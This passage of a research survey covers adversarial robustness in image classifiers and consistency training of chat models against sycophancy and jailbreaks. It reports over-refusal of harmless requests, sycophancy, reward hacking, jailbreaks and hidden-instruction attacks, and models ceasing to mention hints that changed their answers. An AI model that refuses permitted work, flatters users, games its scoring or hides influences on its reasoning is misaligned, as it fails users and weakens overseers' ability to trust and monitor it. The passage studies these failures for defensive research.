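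AR-AT's improvement, however, seems to come less from making features more constant than from protecting the features of unmodified images. Waseda and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the features of original and attacked images, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The network trained with the original penalty reached 0.9985 but was less accurate. AR-AT reached 0.945, almost the same as ordinary adversarial training (0.942) and lower than TRADES (0.969).

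### Learning from a standard network

Distillation can also use a standard network as the teacher. LBGAT (2021) trains a robust network so that its predictions for attacked images match a standard network's predictions for the originals. ARREST (2023) matches internal features instead. The robust network must still give nearly constant predictions within each ball, but the standard network supplies the target. Robust self-training similarly uses a standard network to label extra images.

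Waseda and colleagues suggest that distillation works for the same reasons as AR-AT. The standard network is separate, so attacked images cannot spoil its features, and it has its own batch normalisation. The table gives their comparison for a wide residual network, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
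|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 86.1% | 46.3% | 59.8% | 23.9% |
| TRADES | 84.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 26.9% |
| LBGAT | 88.2% | 52.6% | 68.2% | 26.9% |
| ARREST | 90.2% | 50.2% | 73.1% | 24.3% |
| AR-AT | 90.9% | 50.8% | 72.5% | 24.2% |
| AR-AT, averaged parameters | 90.1% | 54.0% | 72.4% | 27.3% |

LBGAT had almost four points more clean accuracy than TRADES on CIFAR-10 and more than ten points more on CIFAR-100, and was no less robust. RobustBench's tests on CIFAR-10 show a similar difference, with 88.2% clean accuracy for LBGAT and 84.9% for TRADES, and nearly equal robust accuracy. The method in the last row of the table has an advantage over the others because it averages parameters from different points in training, which might also have helped the other methods.

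### Mixing a standard and a robust network

A mixed classifier keeps both networks and combines their probabilities:

p(x) = (1 − w) · p_standard(x) + w · p_robust(x)

Suppose the robust network's weight w is 0.7, and it wrongly gives an unmodified cat image a 40% probability of "cat" and 60% of "dog". If the standard network gives "cat" 99%, the mixture gives it 58% and corrects the mistake. Under attack, the standard network's probability for "cat" may fall to zero. If the robust network still gives "cat" 80%, the mixture gives it 56% and is still right. But if the robust network gives only 60%, the mixture gives 42% and gets the image wrong, although the robust network alone would have got it right.

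The mixture therefore works best when the robust network is much more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. MixedNUTS, a method from 2024, transforms the robust network's scores to increase this difference and needs no further training. A related method, adaptive smoothing, uses a third network to choose w for each image. With both methods, the label can stay constant in the ball even though the probabilities vary widely.

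On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists MixedNUTS with 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy, and adaptive smoothing with 95.2% and 68.1%. The robust network in each mixture is a large one trained with 50 million generated images. A single network of that design, trained with the same number of generated images, has 93.3% clean and 70.7% robust accuracy. Mixing raises clean accuracy by about two points but lowers robust accuracy by one to three points, and every prediction requires running at least two networks.

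A single network can also adapt its weights to each input. In *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023), such a network reached 93.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.1% for a larger network trained with helper examples. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower, at 44.6% compared with 51.8%. Under a weaker multi-step attack, its accuracy was 50.9%, only about three points below the larger network's.

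### Training on generated images

If limited data causes most of the loss in clean accuracy, more training images should recover it without any change to the constraint. Diffusion models can generate these images in almost any quantity. The table shows CIFAR-10 results from RobustBench, with the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced for each model. The first four rows use the same network design, and the last uses a deeper version.

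| Generated images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 1 million | 2021 | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 100 million | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million, better diffusion model | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 300 million, deeper network | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Between the first and fourth rows, clean accuracy rose by eight points and robust accuracy by almost fourteen. The quality of the images seems to matter more than their number. Going from one million images to 100 million barely changed clean accuracy, but using 50 million images from a better diffusion model came with a gain of 4.5 points. Training procedures also improved over these years, so the images may not account for all of the gains.

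### How far more data and larger networks can go

The last row of the table comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using seven settings of image quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss:

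L = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, while E remains. B and E also depend on image quality, which Bartoldson and colleagues measure by how closely the generated images resemble real ones as a group.

According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for its training set. A smaller network trained on more images, with the same amount of computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 93.1%. With more computation, robust accuracy then reached a record 73.7%.

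The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their estimate extrapolates far beyond their experiments, which used a little over 10²² operations in total, and better training methods could change the curve.

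Bartoldson and colleagues then looked for the source of the remaining errors. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, tried to label the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, 7.3% of the test set, counted as invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing a different animal.

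If people labelled the remaining 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. Excluding the invalid images would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

The attack did not cause all of the human errors. People also misread more than a tenth of the unmodified versions of these 2,629 images, which accounts for about a third of their 9.5-point shortfall. Only three people took part, all from the research team, so the match between their 90.5% accuracy and the predicted plateau could also be partly a coincidence.

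Still, the study complicates the view that photographs rarely change class at 8/255. Attacks on a very robust network must alter the visible object more than attacks on a fragile one, so invalid images may become more common as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks during training also create invalid images, in which case the network learns the wrong label for a few of them. That would explain little of the clean accuracy that early defences lost, but it could matter more now that the loss is smaller.

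### Current scores and the best standard models

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with standard classifiers. For each dataset, the table shows the leading robust models beside the most accurate standard model. The last column gives the average gap in clean accuracy across all the robust models, each compared with a standard network of the same or a similar design.

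| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Leading robust entry, clean | Leading robust entry, attacked | Best standard model | Average gap for similar designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The best standard models often have different designs and more training data, so comparing against them exaggerates how much clean accuracy is lost to local constancy. The average gap is a fairer measure, but it includes old defences. About half of the comparisons also use a related design because no result exists for the same one. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may miss more recent records.

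For CIFAR-10, the remaining loss in clean accuracy could be small. RobustBench lists a standard wide residual network with 94.8% clean accuracy, only 1.1 points above the best robust network. But that standard network is smaller and was trained without generated images. A fair comparison would require training a standard network of the same size as the robust one on the same 300 million images.

### Gains that disappeared under stronger attacks

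Some methods seem to solve the trade-off only because they were tested weakly. RobustBench lists four methods from 2019 with clean accuracies between 90% and 93%, but their accuracies fall to between 29% and 37% under AutoAttack. The network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.1% clean accuracy and 44.0% under the same attack. A 2020 method that regularises the Jacobian has 93.8% clean accuracy and 0.3% robust accuracy, and another from that year that clusters the features has 91.0% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

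AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. MeanSparse (2024) modifies an adversarially trained network by replacing each feature that is close to its average value with that average, so small changes to the feature disappear. This makes part of the network exactly locally constant, but it also removes the gradient that an attack needs. An adapted attack can still compute a useful gradient by using a smooth substitute for the operation. The table shows robust accuracy before and after the modification, from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists.

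| Original network | Original | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, earlier network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the adapted attack left the modified network less robust than the original. An attack designed for MixedNUTS, however, lowered its robust accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.7%. The leading ImageNet entry also uses MeanSparse, and its robust accuracy of 62.1% was measured with AutoAttack alone, so the true figure may be lower.

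## Constant behaviour under rewording in language models

If we change every pixel of a photograph slightly, the result is still a photograph. Words cannot be changed this gradually, so researchers who want a language model's behaviour to stay constant under rewording must first decide which texts count as neighbours.

### What counts as a nearby text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. One possible neighbourhood is a ball around these embeddings, defined as it is for pixels. A small enough shift should keep the meaning, because the original token is still the closest one. But the shifted embeddings usually match no token, so no typed text could produce them. Robustness inside this ball is useful only if it also makes the model robust on real text.

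A second kind of neighbourhood allows a limited share of the tokens to change. Park, Kim and Kang (2021), in *Consistency Training with Virtual Adversarial Discrete Perturbation*, set the limit at 25%, or five tokens in a sentence of 20. With ten candidates for each position, there are over 1.5 billion ways to replace five tokens. Their method uses candidates to which another language model assigns a high probability in that position, but these need not be synonyms, so "bad" could replace "good" in "the film was good".

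Most studies of chat models instead wrap a request in extra text, such as the user's opinion or a fictional setting. *Position* (2026) writes the goal as f(g(x)) = f(x), where g changes the prompt and f is the model's behaviour. Wrapping is the most likely of the three to keep the meaning if the original question stays word for word, although the extra text may contain useful information. Some wrappings rewrite the request completely and keep only its purpose.

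### Early smoothness penalties for text classifiers

Virtual adversarial training penalises the largest change in predicted probabilities near an input. It was first applied to text by shifting embeddings, and Park and colleagues later applied it to word substitutions. As usual with this method, the divergence between the original and new predictions has no slope at the original input. They therefore exaggerated the original prediction before comparing it with the new one, for example by turning probabilities of 80% and 20% into 94% and 6%. This gives the divergence a slope, which can be used to find the substitutions that would change the prediction most.

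The following results are now mainly of historical interest. With ten labelled articles per class, a news classifier reached 79.4% accuracy with ordinary training, 82.3% with the embedding penalty, 83.8% with random substitutions and 86.2% with worst-case substitutions from the same candidates. With 2,500 labelled articles per class, worst-case substitutions improved on ordinary training by only 0.7 points.

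### Matching answers or activations

A chat model writes whole answers, so it has no short list of class probabilities to hold constant. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two alternatives, both of which pair a plain prompt with a wrapped version of it.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) has the model answer the plain prompt, then trains it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt.

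Activation consistency training, or ACT, matches the internal features, which this literature calls activations. It minimises the average over layers l and token positions t of

‖h(wrapped, l, t) − h₀(plain, l, t)‖²

h stands for the activations of the model in training, and h₀ for those of the original model, which stay fixed. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because matching every position made training unstable. These tokens include the whole question if the wrapping comes before it, but may be only the few formatting tokens before the answer if the wrapping rewrites the request.

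Irpan and colleagues first checked whether matching activations could work. They copied the plain prompt's activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read a wrapped prompt in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model avoided the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. With ACT training, the rate was 64%.

### Ability and helpfulness in place of clean accuracy

The researchers tested two failures, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in text that makes a model fulfil it, though the model would refuse if asked plainly.

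Each test needs its own counterpart to clean accuracy. A model that refused every request would resist every jailbreak, just as a classifier that always gives the same label resists every attack. For sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues used accuracy on the unmodified questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For jailbreaks, they used the share of harmless requests that the model answers.

The table shows results for two Google models, with separate training for sycophancy and jailbreaks. XSTest and WildJailbreak supply harmless requests that look harmful.

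| Model and training | Avoids wrong suggestion | MMLU accuracy | Jailbreaks that succeed (ClearHarm) | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 67.8% | 81.4% | 76.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 79.5% | 82.3% | 11.0% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ACT | 80.1% | 83.3% | 56.3% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
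| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

Gemma became less sycophantic without losing general ability. Gemini started out less sycophantic, so it improved less, and its MMLU accuracy fell slightly.

The trade-off is clearest for jailbreaks. BCT stopped almost all of them on Gemini, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. ACT caused fewer refusals but stopped far fewer jailbreaks. The harmless test sets are small (86 and 105 requests), so chance could explain some of the XSTest differences, but not Gemini's 25-point drop on WildJailbreak.

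The training data probably contributed to this over-refusal. Every jailbreak example trained the model to refuse, and none contained a suspicious-looking request that it should answer. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such examples would help. They also found gentler BCT settings that caused less over-refusal but stopped fewer jailbreaks.

### Over-refusal after adversarial training on embeddings

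Adversarial training can also use the embedding ball directly. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) search for small shifts to the embeddings of harmful requests, which takes far less computation than searching for real words. They found that the resulting robustness could carry over to attacks in real text.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) writes the loss for this kind of training in two parts:

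−E [ log p(refusal | attacked request) + log(1 − p(harmful answer | attacked request)) ] − E [ log p(answer | ordinary request) ]

The last term serves the same purpose as the classification loss on unmodified images in TRADES. It may not prevent refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, since it is computed on ordinary instructions, which rarely resemble harmful requests. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), which attacks activations, therefore also measures refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts close in meaning to harmful ones.

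*AnchorRep* (2026) uses 500 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects to test a defence that changes a model's internal representations. The effect on refusals varies greatly between models.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused before | Harmless prompts refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 39.6% | 35.2% |
| Mistral | 18.0% | 10.0% |
| Vicuna | 23.6% | 36.4% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 34.6% | 35.6% |
| Phi-3 | 29.6% | 24.6% |

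Over-refusal rose sharply only in Vicuna and fell in three of the other models, so a defence does not have to make a model less helpful.

### Training on the model's own attempts

BCT trains a model to reproduce fixed answers, which may teach it little about other wrappings. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model write its own answer to the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy, which sees only the plain prompt, then scores each token yₜ of that answer. Training lowers

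log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt) − log p_frozen(yₜ | plain prompt)

If a wrong suggestion raises the probability of answering "C" from 10% to 60%, the log probability rises by ln 6, or about 1.8, and training pushes the probability back down.

Across three models, the new method reduced the share of questions on which the model chose the wrong answer the user suggested from 15.4% to 8.1%, while training on fixed answers reduced it to 11.2%. Some of these choices are ordinary mistakes that the model would make without a suggestion. The new method removed 76–85% of the shift caused by the suggestion, and training on fixed answers removed 36–72%.

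Training on fixed answers can badly damage a model's general ability. Sycophancy training of this kind lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three tests of reasoning and instruction-following by 15 to 35 points, while the new method lowered them by at most about 7. After jailbreak training on fixed answers, the same model scored below 10% on all three tests and refused many more harmless requests. Overtraining may explain part of this decline, since Han and colleagues went through 100 jailbreak prompts nine times, whereas Irpan and colleagues made a single pass over at least 830 examples.

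*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared ACT with BCT on five models that write out their reasoning before answering. ACT usually resisted attackers trained against the defended model better than BCT did, but lowered MMLU scores by a few points. The paper also tested attacks that hide instructions in the data a model reads. On gpt-oss-20b, BCT did better against a fixed list of these attacks, but trained attackers succeeded 57% of the time against BCT and 37% against ACT.

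Neither BCT nor matching internal states is best for every failure. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a model not to give distressed-sounding answers after repeated rejection. BCT nearly eliminated these answers, but all three methods that matched internal states made them more common.

### When the answer ought to change

Changing one word can change the right answer. In an example from Han and colleagues, a user asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old, and a good answer includes a warning that the child could choke. Replacing "month" with "year" makes the warning unnecessary. A neighbourhood that allows a quarter of the words to change contains both requests, so training for constant answers across it would cause excessive invariance, as in the networks that still classified a digit as a 3 after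 it had become a 5.

XSTest tests for this problem with 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 contrasting prompts that are unsafe, according to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025). A model that responds only to alarming words will fail on one group or the other.

The text wrapped around a question can also contain information that a model should use. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with four methods, which matched answers, activations, attention patterns or the rate at which the model gave the suggested answer. They then added hints to questions that the models got wrong without help, pointing to either the right answer or another wrong one.

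Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of these questions. Training made them ignore correct hints about as much as wrong ones. Depending on the method and model, the drop for correct hints ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints.

This result follows from the training objective, which is lowest when the model ignores the hint. Whether ignoring hints does harm depends on how often they are right. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without help. If users' suggestions are right 80% of the time, always following them would raise accuracy by 20 points, so a model that gives a constant answer discards useful evidence. If they are right only 20% of the time, as in the training data of Gupta and colleagues, always following them would lower accuracy by 40 points, so a constant answer is better.

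Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT more selective by using target answers that depended on whether the hint was right. This mostly weakened the resistance to wrong hints as well.

The models were also too sensitive to where the hint appeared. All training hints came before the question, and on the test set every method removed at least 80% of the harmful influence of hints in that position. When the hint came at the very end of the prompt, the methods that match activations or attention patterns removed less than 10%. Training with BCT on hints in four positions extended the protection to the end, but the models still did not distinguish right hints from wrong ones.

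### Where the analogy with image classifiers fails

Researchers have no agreed distance between texts. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general objective as

E [ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ]

where τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting the same request x. The designer must choose the presentations, the output f to compare and the measure d of disagreement. An image defence involves similar choices, but a standard ℓ∞ radius at least lets researchers compare results. Two "consistent" chat models may have learned to ignore entirely different things.

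Most requests have no single correct answer to use as a label. Consistency training instead uses the model's own answer to the plain prompt, so it can spread a mistake. Africa and Mani demonstrated this with models deliberately made sycophantic. ACT raised the sycophancy rate by an average of 18.8 points and BCT by 10.0, although BCT's results varied so much between runs that chance could explain its increase. The same methods cut reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by 55.2 and 48.5 points respectively. Irpan and colleagues avoided the problem in their jailbreak experiments by keeping only examples where the model had refused the plain request.

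Matching a whole answer also constrains parts of it that should be free to change. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that BCT made models less likely to mention a hint even when the hint had changed their answer, which makes its influence harder to notice when reading the model's reasoning.

Their alternative matches only how often the model gives the suggested answer with and without the hint, so the rest of the answer can vary freely. If the model gives that answer in 40% of attempts with the hint and 5% without, each attempt that follows the hint receives a reward of −0.21 and each one that doesn't receives +0.14. On kinds of hint absent from training, this reduced sycophancy at least as much as BCT, and the models remained about as likely to mention the hints. The method needed only 64 training questions,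 compared with 2,048 for BCT, but took 128 samples for each version of each question.

Chat models have no certificate as strong as those for image classifiers. A certified radius covers every image in a ball, but nobody can define the set of all rewordings that keep a request's meaning, and a guarantee for a small embedding ball would leave most of them out. Researchers therefore test the robustness of chat models by attacking them, which can miss a wording that works. Han and colleagues report that their method stopped nearly 99% of attacks from an attacker trained against each model. This is encouraging, but a different attacker might still succeed.
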